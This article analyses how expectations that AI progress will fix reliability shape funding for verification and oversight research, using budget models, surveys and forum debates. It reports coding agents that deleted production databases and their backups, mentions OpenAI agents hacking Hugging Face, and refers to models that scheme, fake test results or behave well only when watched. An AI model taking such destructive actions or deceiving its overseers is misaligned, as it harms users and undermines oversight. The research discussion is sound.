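# How Expectations That AI Progress Will Fix Reliability Affect Safety Research Funding

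## What solvability beliefs are and why they could affect funding

A solvability belief is an expectation, with or without systematic evidence, about whether, how and when someone or something will solve a technical problem. An important one in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably a system does what it should, as distinct from its best or average performance. Many people who build AI expect its reliability problems to shrink as models improve. This expectation could affect the research on checking and supervising AI that companies, charities and governments fund. Some of that research is a poor use of money if better models will remove the faults anyway. But if funders wrongly expect this, they will underfund the research and the faults will remain.

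On 24 April 2026, for example, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. This was the live database its customers relied on. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the single command it sent to Railway, the startup's cloud provider, also deleted the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage, though PocketOS later recovered the data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. When he asked the agent for an explanation, its answer described an unchecked guess, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude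 wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. That answer is weak evidence about the cause because models compose such explanations after the event.

Two well-known engineers had already disagreed about questions like whether the next model would have avoided the mistake, though neither was talking about PocketOS. One was Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. In a February 2026 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, transcribed in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he advised founders to build for the model that will exist in six months and to find what today's model does badly, "because it's going to get good at it". He saw little lasting value in scaffolding, the instructions and extra software that developers wrap around a model. Scaffolding might improve performance by 10 or 20 percent, he said, but the next model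 wipes out the advantage, so a developer can either keep rebuilding it or wait for the next model to bring the same gain. Cherny was talking about how well models code, not how rarely they delete things.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is less optimistic that reliability will come without extra work. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called reliability a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, 99 percent is the second, 99.9 percent is the third, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". His team at Tesla added two or three nines in about five years. An agent that carries out a thousand operations a day would fail ten times a day at 99 percent reliability and once a day at 99.9 percent. Patel objected that language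 models now supply the perception and common sense that self-driving engineers had to build by hand. Karpathy replied that he did not know how much work this saved.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Karpathy calls the problems tractable, and his claim concerns how much work they need, not who does it. If AI companies do that work while building their next models, the problems are solved by default, meaning that ordinary AI progress or commercial pressure solves them without extra safety funding. This would still take longer than six months. His argument does count against the hope that any single release will solve them.

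### How reliability differs from average performance

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide it into four dimensions. Consistency means that the system behaves the same way when run again under identical conditions. Robustness means that it copes when a tool breaks or a user rephrases the request. Predictability means that it gives a good indication of when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that any failures stay within tolerable bounds.

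Their measure of outcome consistency shows why an average is not enough. Run each of *T* tasks several times, write *p̂ₜ* for the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task *t*, and compute

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t).$$

An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half has an average success rate of 50 percent and a consistency of 1, the maximum. A second agent that succeeds half the time on every task has the same average but a consistency of 0. A user can learn to work around the first agent because it always fails on the same tasks, but can't predict when the second will fail.

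Rabanser and colleagues name an objection to their own approach, which is that enough capability makes reliability redundant. This is a solvability belief, and their formula partly supports it. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time on every task scores about 0.96 for consistency, so an average success rate near 100 percent does mean consistent outcomes. But it doesn't limit how severe the remaining failures are, which could be badly formatted dates or deleted databases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

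### Scaling and the bitter lesson

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power and data, in training or when they answer, with broadly the same methods. Much of the confidence that models will keep improving comes from a regularity that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data or its computing power grows. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the basic form as

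$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where *C* is the amount of computing power (or data, or model size), *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and α sets how fast it gets there. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and halving it would take roughly a million times. The exponent is in fact small in many language-model experiments, so each modest gain costs a large multiple of computing power. But the curve has held over a wide range, and a developer who can forecast next year's loss will naturally feel able to forecast other things.

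*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the best-known scaling laws concern test loss, the error on text kept out of training. Test loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a predicted fall in test loss does not by itself show that a particular rare but serious mistake will disappear.

The expectation also comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers tend to work as though computing power were fixed. They add what they know about the problem and see a short-term improvement, then stall while simpler methods overtake theirs as computing gets cheaper. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried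 to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognition systems had already outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay is partly about how to allocate effort. He wrote that the two approaches need not conflict, but in practice "time spent on one is time not spent on the other". That reasoning could easily lead an engineer to Cherny's advice about scaffolding, and a framed copy of the essay hangs in the Claude Code team's area at Anthropic, according to the newsletter Product Tapas. The lesson is harder to extend to reliability research. Sutton's cases all concern how well a system performs, and he chose them as prominent examples, so they are not a sample of every problem that more computing power might have solved. A rule that blocks an agent from deleting a live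 database also limits the damage from a mistake by any model, rather than trying to teach the model how to think.

### Three versions of the belief, and its opposite

The simplest solvability belief is that scale will fix the problem. Cherny came close to this view in July 2026, when he called a new model, Claude Opus 5, "our least prompt injectable model yet", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. But a new model may improve because of scale or because of targeted work that the developer paid for, and only improvement from scale would count as a fix by default.

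Days later, a developer reported that Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal project, according to the Russian-language news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The agent ran a tool that needs a disposable copy of the database, but gave it the address of the real one, and all 22 tables were lost. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov puts much of the blame on the access the developer had granted, without isolation or manual confirmation. These two accidents with successive models can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted how often either model left a database intact.

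Another version of the belief is that customers will force companies to fix unreliability. Some of this pressure is visible. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* advertises a new version of its database software that puts dangerous commands out of an agent's reach instead of adding sterner warnings. This commercial fix does not depend on the next model being smarter. But customers can only punish failures that they notice and can attribute to someone. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* recounts that after an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show in 2026, the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Customers also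 tolerate a good deal of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

The remaining version is the belief that future AI will do the research that fixes the problem. This is mainly a belief about timing. A funder who holds it might save money until AI systems are good enough at research, or spend it now on getting them there. But unreliable systems would be doing the research on reliability, so somebody would have to check their work. The Claude Code team already faces a small version of this problem. Willison reports that the team increasingly relies on automated review for the outer layers of its product, while people still review critical changes by hand.

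A contrasting belief is that nobody can solve the problem before AI systems do serious damage. A funder who thinks the work is hopeless has as little reason to pay for it as one who thinks it is unnecessary, and may prefer to spend on slowing AI down or restricting its use. The case for funding research is strongest between these extremes, around Karpathy's view that the problems are tractable but difficult, provided that extra money would speed up the solution.

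### The research at stake and who pays for it

Verification research tries to prove, or otherwise rigorously check, that a system or its output meets a stated requirement. For example, given an image classifier *f*, an image *x* and a small number ε, researchers try to prove that *f* assigns the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most ε. Such a proof covers all of these images, whereas testing could try a million of them and miss the one that fools the classifier. However, the proof covers only the stated requirement, and "do what the user would want" is very hard to state precisely.

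Oversight research studies how people, with or without AI help, can supervise, evaluate and correct AI systems. For example, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents to rate their own confidence afterwards. They used another language model to judge whether the agents had broken rules, and they acknowledge that this step has reliability problems of its own.

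The same study is a fair guide to where the money comes from. Princeton University programmes and two philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, funded it. OpenAI and Google, whose models were among those tested, contributed computing credits. AI companies also fund such research directly by employing researchers, and governments fund it through research councils and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

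Cherny's advice bears most directly on investors, the other source of money. Investing in a startup that sells checks on AI agents is a bet that the next model will not make those checks pointless. Philanthropies worry instead about a grant's counterfactual value, meaning what it achieves beyond what would have happened without it. If companies are about to fix a fault anyway, a grant to fix it has little counterfactual value, even when the research is excellent.

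### From a belief to a budget

A solvability belief can reduce research funding only if someone holds it, it reaches someone who controls a budget, and the budget changes as a result. Whether that change was a mistake depends on whether the belief proves right. Each of these points requires different evidence.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds the belief | Surveys, interviews, forum debates | Whether anyone with money shares it |
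| It reaches a person with a budget | Funding decisions whose stated reasons mention it | How often funders think it and write nothing down |
| The budget changes | Grant records; studies of how expectations steer research | Why it changed, and which projects nobody proposed |
| The belief proves right or wrong | Measurements of successive models; the record of past predictions | Whether the next problem will behave like the last |

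A budget model calculates how much a solvability belief should shift funding under given assumptions. It helps interpret all of this evidence, but it does not show that any funder behaves that way.

Cherny's interview provides evidence for only part of the chain. He clearly holds a version of the belief, at least about coding, and he expressed it to partners at Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups. The interview cannot show whether the firm has since turned down a company that sells checks on agents. The best evidence for that kind of question is an itemised grant, a single recorded award with a known funder, purpose and amount. A pledge or an annual total is much less useful because it can stay the same while money moves from one kind of research to another.

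A belief can also affect funding even if it isn't widely held, because funders and researchers respond to what they think their colleagues believe. A misperceived consensus is a view that people in a group wrongly think most of the group holds. If safety researchers each assume that everyone else expects reliability to come by default, some may never propose reliability research, and grant records will not show a rejection because there was no proposal to reject.

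The belief can be tested only against predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The usual standard is calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, so about 80 percent of the claims someone makes with 80 percent confidence should be true. Much of what engineers say about the next model includes neither a probability nor a date. Karpathy did estimate that agents that could work like an employee were about ten years away, and he told Patel that this rested partly on intuition from about fifteen years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out.

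## A budget model of what such a belief should change

Philanthropic funders often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. Karnofsky called the middle factor tractability. The word "solvability" came with a quantitative version that Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed in late 2014, and that the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted. It defines the three factors so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

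$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

Suppose solving 1 percent of a problem is worth $10 million, and funders already spend $20 million on it. If another $200,000, a 1 percent increase, solves 0.05 percent of the problem, it does $500,000 of good, or $2.50 per dollar.

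The formula has no separate term for the chance that the problem will be solved without the funder. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* includes this chance in solvability, and distinguishes direct effort on a problem from indirect effort by people working on something else. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research, so doubling the small amount spent directly on ageing would solve less of the problem than its neglect suggests. For AI reliability, the indirect effort is everything companies spend on better models. Giving this chance its own term makes its effect easier to see, but a funder who has already lowered a solvability score for this reason shouldn't discount the problem a second time.

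### Discounting for a default solution

Let *d* be the probability that a default solution arrives in time to prevent the harm that concerns the funder. Extra funding matters only if no such solution arrives in time, so its expected value is multiplied by 1 − *d*.

Expecting someone to fix reliability eventually, but not necessarily in time, is a poor reason to stop funding research, because more money can make the solution arrive sooner. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt points out that if a funder does not pay for research, someone else will usually do it later. An extra dollar then brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years, where *R* is annual spending when the solution arrives. If *R* is $100 million and the solution is worth $1 billion a year, that dollar does about $10 of good even though the solution was certain to come.

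To turn the discount into a budget, the funder needs to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt argues in a separate essay that returns to a whole field of research are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending adds a similar benefit. The argument assumes that the difficulty of problems is spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that difficulty is not strongly linked to benefit, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. A field will then have about as many problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. If researchers take the easiest problems first, they solve a similar number with each tenfold increase in spending. The approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, which is a reason for caution in applying it to a field as young as the verification of modern AI.

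With equal stakes and logarithmic returns, spending *xᵢ* on each problem *i* produces a total value of

$$V = \sum_i (1-d_i)\,\ln x_i .$$

The next dollar on problem *i* is worth (1 − *dᵢ*)/*xᵢ*. At the best split this must be the same for every problem, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from one to another. Each problem's share of the budget is therefore

$$\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j} = \frac{1-d_i}{\sum_j (1-d_j)} .$$

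A funder who gives problem A a *d* of 0.2 and verification a *d* of 0.8 weights them 0.8 and 0.2, so A gets 80 percent of the money and verification 20 percent. If the true *d* for verification is 0.4, its weight should have been 0.6, and the right split is 57 to 43. The mistake has cut verification's funding by more than half. The total loss is proportionally smaller, because the misplaced money still does some good on problem A. By the formula for *V*, the funder does as well as one who divided the money correctly but had about an eighth less of it.

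These shares apply to total spending on each problem, whoever pays. A funder who controls only part of the total should therefore fund whichever problem is furthest below its share, which is how the model accounts for neglectedness.

Errors matter most when a funder is nearly certain. With *d* still 0.2 for problem A, verification gets 11 percent of the budget if its *d* is 0.9, but just over 1 percent if its *d* is 0.99. That is a ninefold difference in funding, and few people can reliably tell 90 percent confidence from 99 percent on a question like this.

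If a funder becomes equally optimistic about every problem, so that each 1 − *d* falls by half, the shares don't change. The belief can then only reduce the total, by making AI safety as a whole look worse than other causes such as malaria. An optimist who wants to move money within the field has to explain why one problem is more likely than another to solve itself. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* makes this argument against people who dismiss research into preventing vast suffering because aligned AIs could do it later. Leading plans for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also hand much of the work to AIs, so the same discount should apply to alignment research. One commenter replied that they already discounted it for this reason.

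### Why pessimism also cuts funding

The calculation so far has treated all the problems as equally responsive to money. Now let *s* be the chance that extra research succeeds where the default has failed. The value of funding is proportional to (1 − *d*)*s*, and this product replaces 1 − *d* in the budget formula. Here are three invented problems with equal stakes:

| The funder's view | *d* | *s* | (1 − *d*)*s* | Budget share |
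|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 13% |
| Hard but tractable | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Will almost certainly solve itself | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 20% |

The nearly hopeless problem most needs outside help, but it gets the least money because help rarely works. The middle problem has the highest value because *s* rises with *d* in this table, as it would if the faults that companies can easily fix were also easy for grant-funded researchers to fix. If *s* were exactly proportional to *d*, the value would be proportional to *d*(1 − *d*), which peaks at *d* = 0.5. But *s* need not rise with *d*. Companies might ignore a problem that researchers could solve cheaply, because no customer would pay for the answer. Such a problem has a low *d* and a high *s*, which gives it a higher value than any problem in the table.

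80,000 Hours gives ageing as a real case of pessimism, since one reason for its neglect is that many scientists believe it very hard to solve. But difficulty alone has less effect than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of a dollar of research as

$$\frac{p\,B}{R\,\ln(y/z)},$$

where *B* is the annual benefit of a solution, *R* is current annual spending, *z* is the total spent so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time that total reaches *y*. For nuclear fusion he tried *B* = $1,000 billion, *R* = $5 billion and an even chance of success after a hundred times as much work, which gives about $22 per dollar. If fusion needed ten thousand times as much work, with the same chance of success, the logarithm would only double and the return would fall to about $11. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.005, however, would cut the return to 22 cents. A funder who thinks verification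 is very hard still has reason to pay for it, while one who thinks it is impossible does not.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* similarly claims that tractability usually varies by only two or three orders of magnitude. Beliefs about default solutions have no such limit, because 1 − *d* can get as close to zero as the funder's confidence allows. In this model, confidence that a problem will be solved by default can therefore cut a budget more than doubts about tractability can, unless the funder thinks the work is hopeless.

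The model's inputs are guesses, though, so its outputs are no more reliable. When 80,000 Hours compares whole problem areas, it treats a gap of three points or fewer on its logarithmic scale as a close call, and three points is roughly a thirtyfold difference in value. The largest gap in the table above is about fivefold. Someone choosing between grants in a field they know well could reasonably act on a smaller gap, but a funder who cut verification because it scored 0.015 in a spreadsheet and something else scored 0.05 would be relying heavily on guesses.

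### When AI makes verification cheaper

The AI progress that makes people optimistic about reliability may also make reliability research more productive. An AI system that drafts proofs or searches for failures makes verification cheaper, which can raise the amount a funder should spend.

If returns are strictly logarithmic, a fall in the price of verification alone gives the funder no reason to change how it splits its budget. When the cost of a unit of verification halves, the same money buys twice as much, but ln(2*x*) equals ln *x* plus a constant, so the next dollar spent on verification is worth the same as before.

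Funding rises if returns diminish more slowly than that. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the work done, and two problems with equal *d* share a budget equally. Halving the cost of work on one of them should raise its share from 50 to 67 percent. Funding can also rise because AI makes a hopeless project feasible, which increases *s*. Suppose better models raise the chance that companies solve a verification problem by default from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance that extra research succeeds from 0.1 to 0.3. The value of funding then rises from 0.05 to 0.09, even though the funder is more optimistic about the default. The value would stay the same if *s* rose by the same factor as 1 − *d* fell, which is 5/3 here.

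So confidence that AI will improve isn't enough for a funder to decide which way to move the budget. The decision also depends on whether the improvement mainly removes the faults or mainly makes it easier to find them and prove things about them.

### The case for waiting

If AI will make research cheaper next year, a funder might wait until then to spend the money. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out a version of this choice for astronomers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

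They supposed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take *N* months on today's machine can start now, or it can start on a faster machine after a delay of *w* months. With the delay it finishes after

$$T(w) = w + N\,2^{-w/18}$$

months. This is smallest when

$$w^{*} = t_c \ln\!\left(\frac{N}{t_c}\right), \qquad t_c = \frac{18}{\ln 2} \approx 26 \text{ months}.$$

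Any job shorter than 26 months should start at once. For a job of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and run it for 26 months, which finishes 3.25 months sooner than starting immediately.

Faster progress strengthens the case for waiting. If AI doubled the speed of some kind of safety research every six months, the threshold would drop from 26 months to under nine. A two-year project would finish soonest if it started after about nine months, and would take about a year and a half in total, including the delay.

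Cotton-Barratt models the same choice for a funder who can spend money now or save it. A dollar of research now is worth *kB*/*z*, where *k* measures tractability, *B* is the annual benefit of a solution, and *z* is total spending on the problem so far. A dollar saved for a year earns interest *i*, so the funder should spend until total spending reaches *kB*/*i*. With *k* = 1/15 and interest of 3 percent, that is about twice the annual benefit. Cotton-Barratt notes that *i* should also include changes in the cost of research. If AI halved that cost every year, *i* would be around 1, and spending should stop at a fifteenth of the annual benefit. Expecting such progress therefore cuts the spending target by a factor of more than thirty. Even so, a solution worth $15 billion a year would justify spending $1 billion before waiting became the better choice.

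The argument for waiting is weaker for safety research than for an astronomer's calculation, because a safety funder doesn't know when the harm will come and half-finished research may still help. The astronomer needs only the final answer, and nothing bad happens if it comes late. In the 41.2-month example, the person who starts immediately has done more work than the person who waits a year for about the first 32 months. If a dangerous system arrives during that period, waiting could mean that less safety work is done by then, even though the person who waits would finish first, in month 38.

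Labour is also harder to postpone than money, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Verification needs people who have spent years learning it, and if nobody funds the field now, few of them may be left to direct the AI systems later. Gottbrath and colleagues could also assume that a faster computer would give correct answers, but a funder waiting for AI to do the research cannot assume that the AI's answers will be correct. Waiting makes most sense for large, well-specified tasks whose results a simple program can check, such as translating existing proofs into a formal language, and less sense for deciding what a system ought to be proved to do.

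### Which problems companies will leave unsolved

"Reliability" is too broad to have a single *d*. A funder needs to know which parts of the problem companies will solve for their own reasons, and people writing about AI safety on forums have argued about this for years.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a 2022 post that the answer depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from useful to powerful enough to transform the world. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research. A slow takeoff gives industry time to encounter many of the same faults in weaker systems and work on them. Safety researchers should then try to anticipate which problems industry will not cover by default. In the budget model, a slow takeoff raises *d* for faults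 that show up early and leaves it low for those that only the most capable systems would have.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on legible problems may do more harm than good. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains open. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to deployment, leaving less time to work on the illegible problems that leaders would overlook and that funders tend to overlook too. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. The discount of 1 − *d* can reduce a grant's value to zero but no lower, whereas if Dai is right, the value can be negative.

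The obvious weakness of the argument is its assumption that leaders will delay a release over a problem they can see. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Fixing known faults doesn't bring a release forward if they weren't delaying it. Another commenter, in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that a mediocre version of the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave was very unlikely to make the company delay a model, so improving the document would make the model safer without making it arrive sooner. Dai replied by restricting the argument to problems that really do delay deployment. This answers the objection, but the argument then applies to fewer grants, and a funder would have to know which problems delay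 deployment.

The same commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger may be when it becomes legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Legible problems are less neglected but more tractable, and Dai had compared them with illegible problems as though both were equally tractable. Dai acknowledges a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some legible problems must be solved before illegible ones. For example, learning to align current models could build the skills needed to align models too capable for people to supervise directly. Dai replies by asking whether there are less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

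Another participant thought Shlegeris had already made the central point in a 2023 talk, which was that the best problems to work on are those that companies don't yet see but will see by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI. Research on such a problem can be ready when companies start looking for it. This is a good case for early verification research even if one expects companies to take reliability seriously later, provided they would otherwise start too late.

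*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies fund safety work until another dollar of it brings them no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on making models more capable. If a charity pays for safety work that a company would have funded anyway, the company can spend less on it and probably puts most of the savings into faster development. The grant's counterfactual value is then close to zero and may be slightly negative, although the post plays down the negative effect because companies' safety budgets are small.

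The post adds a second mechanism that works like a thermostat. Visible accidents make companies and governments more cautious, so they put more effort into safety, which leads to fewer accidents and less caution. Research that prevents the smaller accidents may therefore replace effort that those accidents would have prompted. The post's main example is the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, which gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. One incident is weak evidence for a stable equilibrium, and the post notes that the adjustment can be slow and jerky. It also predicts that the thermostat will stop working once AI systems could take over the world, because a failure might then leave nobody able to respond. A funder who wants to prevent ordinary losses, such as a deleted customer database, can hardly count them as useful warnings.

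How much of the field this affects depends on what customers will pay for. In *ceselder's Shortform*, one participant said alignment was probably the biggest bottleneck on the commercial use of AI agents, since nobody wants an agent that leaks personal data or fakes its test results. The reply partly agreed, but said that research into how models work internally, or into stopping them from scheming against their developers, seemed unlikely to make AI more profitable. By that division, *d* is high for a tool that stops coding agents from making expensive mistakes and much lower for a method of detecting a model that behaves well only under observation.

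Companies also may not spend their savings on speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer that values both safety and usefulness but is in a hurry. If progress in capability has diminishing returns, anything that makes this developer more powerful leads it to spend more on safety. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors.

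Economists call the general pattern risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* finds that the pattern holds when people simply disagree about how large the risk is, but changes when they disagree about how much good additional safety work does. A developer who believes that reliability will come by default disagrees in the second way, because it will think that extra safety work achieves little. It may not respond to a grant as the equilibrium argument predicts, since it would not have paid for the work itself.

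## Surveys of AI and safety researchers

The budget model needs a value for *d*, the probability that companies and ordinary AI progress will solve a problem in time. None of the surveys below included a question about this probability. Their questions covered related matters, such as whether scaling will work or which research deserves more money, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how much reliability respondents expect by default.

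### Belief in scaling, and guesses about how common it is

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The published results cover only the 327 of 480 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5 percent of the researchers who met that condition.

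One statement was a strong version of Sutton's bitter lesson: given all the computing power and data that could come to exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established ..." every important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents could agree or disagree, fully or weakly, with no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 17 percent agreed.

Respondents could reject this statement for reasons unrelated to reliability, because it is false if scaling leaves even one important problem unsolved. The share who expected scaling to fix a particular fault, such as invented facts, was therefore probably higher than 17 percent.

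Respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The average prediction was 47 percent, 30 points higher than the share who did, which was the largest gap in the survey. Michael and colleagues borrowed this method from surveys of philosophers, whose designers suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects what people think their colleagues think. Asking for both opinions and predictions showed that few NLP researchers believed in scaling to this extent, but that on average they expected the field to be about evenly split.

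This result falls just short of a misperceived consensus, since the average respondent thought that a little under half the field agreed, not most of it. The answer format may also exaggerate the gap. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20 percent up to 80–100 percent, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. Someone with no idea would probably choose the middle range, which counts as 50 percent, so such answers pull the average towards 50. This could also explain why respondents underestimated support for some very popular views. For example, 82 percent wanted NLP to make more use of neighbouring sciences, but the average prediction was 53 percent.

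Another question avoids this problem because it used a ranking. Respondents said where they thought the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, then ranked the answers by how popular they expected each to be. They expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer. The most popular was actually better formulation of problems and design of tasks, chosen by 33 percent. Only 12 percent had ranked it first. Guessing the middle of a range can't produce that error, so respondents do seem to have overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scaling.

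Respondents also overestimated how many of them would agree that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical challenges of current systems. The average prediction was again 47 percent, but only 25 percent agreed. They underestimated how many thought the field focused too much on scale, which was 72 percent compared with a prediction of 58 percent.

Michael and colleagues point out that such errors could discourage junior researchers from working on topics they think are important. A grant officer who believes that half the field expects scaling to solve everything might also hesitate to fund an alternative to scaling.

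Suppose a funder uses the share of researchers who believe in scaling as a rough value of *d* for verification. This is crude, since a view's popularity isn't the probability that it is true. If verification competes with a problem whose *d* is 0.2, as in the earlier two-problem budget, it gets 40 percent of the money when the funder uses the predicted share of 47 percent and 51 percent when the funder uses the actual share of 17 percent. A funder could be confident in the prediction and still make this mistake. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident did best, with an average error of 18.5 points.

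But the survey doesn't show that funders share the misperception. About 73 percent of respondents worked in academia, 22 percent in industry, and only 4 percent in non-profit or government jobs. Many heard about the survey on Twitter, where they may also have formed their impressions of the field. They answered months before ChatGPT appeared, so their opinions and predictions have probably changed since.

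### What AI researchers doubted in 2024 and 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave corporate research. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. This result drew the most attention, and van der Weij posted it on an AI safety forum. The question covered current approaches of every kind, not only language models, though TechSpot presented the result as a verdict on adding computing power and data to today's models.

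Whether scaling leads to AGI is a different question from whether it fixes reliability. A researcher could doubt that current methods will ever match human intelligence and still expect the next few models to stop citing legal cases that don't exist. A researcher could also expect scaling to produce AGI without fixing reliability, since a generally intelligent system could still make occasional mistakes such as deleting a database.

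AAAI's questions about factuality and trustworthiness are more relevant here. A factual system doesn't output false statements, and a trustworthy one is also robust, understandable and respectful of human values. Around 60 percent of respondents disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. The rest agreed or took no side, and "soon" could mean one year or ten. Fifty-nine percent also thought trustworthiness was ill-defined, so it is hard to know what they would have accepted as a solution.

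The most popular kind of research on factuality was new neural network architectures, which 73 percent of respondents rated important or very important, followed by external fact-checking tools at 70 percent. The interest in new architectures suggests that many did not expect scaling broadly the same methods to be enough. But AI companies also develop new architectures, so respondents may not have thought the work needed charitable or public money.

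These percentages may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 36 percent answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Those who chose to answer questions about factuality may well work on it, and people who do have more reason than most to think the problem is hard.

AAAI also asked about evaluation, the testing of AI systems. Three quarters of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research, and 8 percent disagreed. But only 58 percent agreed that organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI without more convincing evaluation. AAAI inferred from the difference that respondents feared companies were rushing AI into use without suitable checks. If so, many had limited faith that pressure from customers would make companies build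 reliable AI, although AAAI did not ask about this directly.

The respondents were thinking of the models of 2024. In December of that year, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. AI has become far more capable since then, and the models that deleted the databases of PocketOS and others in 2026 were several generations newer. The survey is good evidence of what this group believed when it answered, but not of what the same people would say now.

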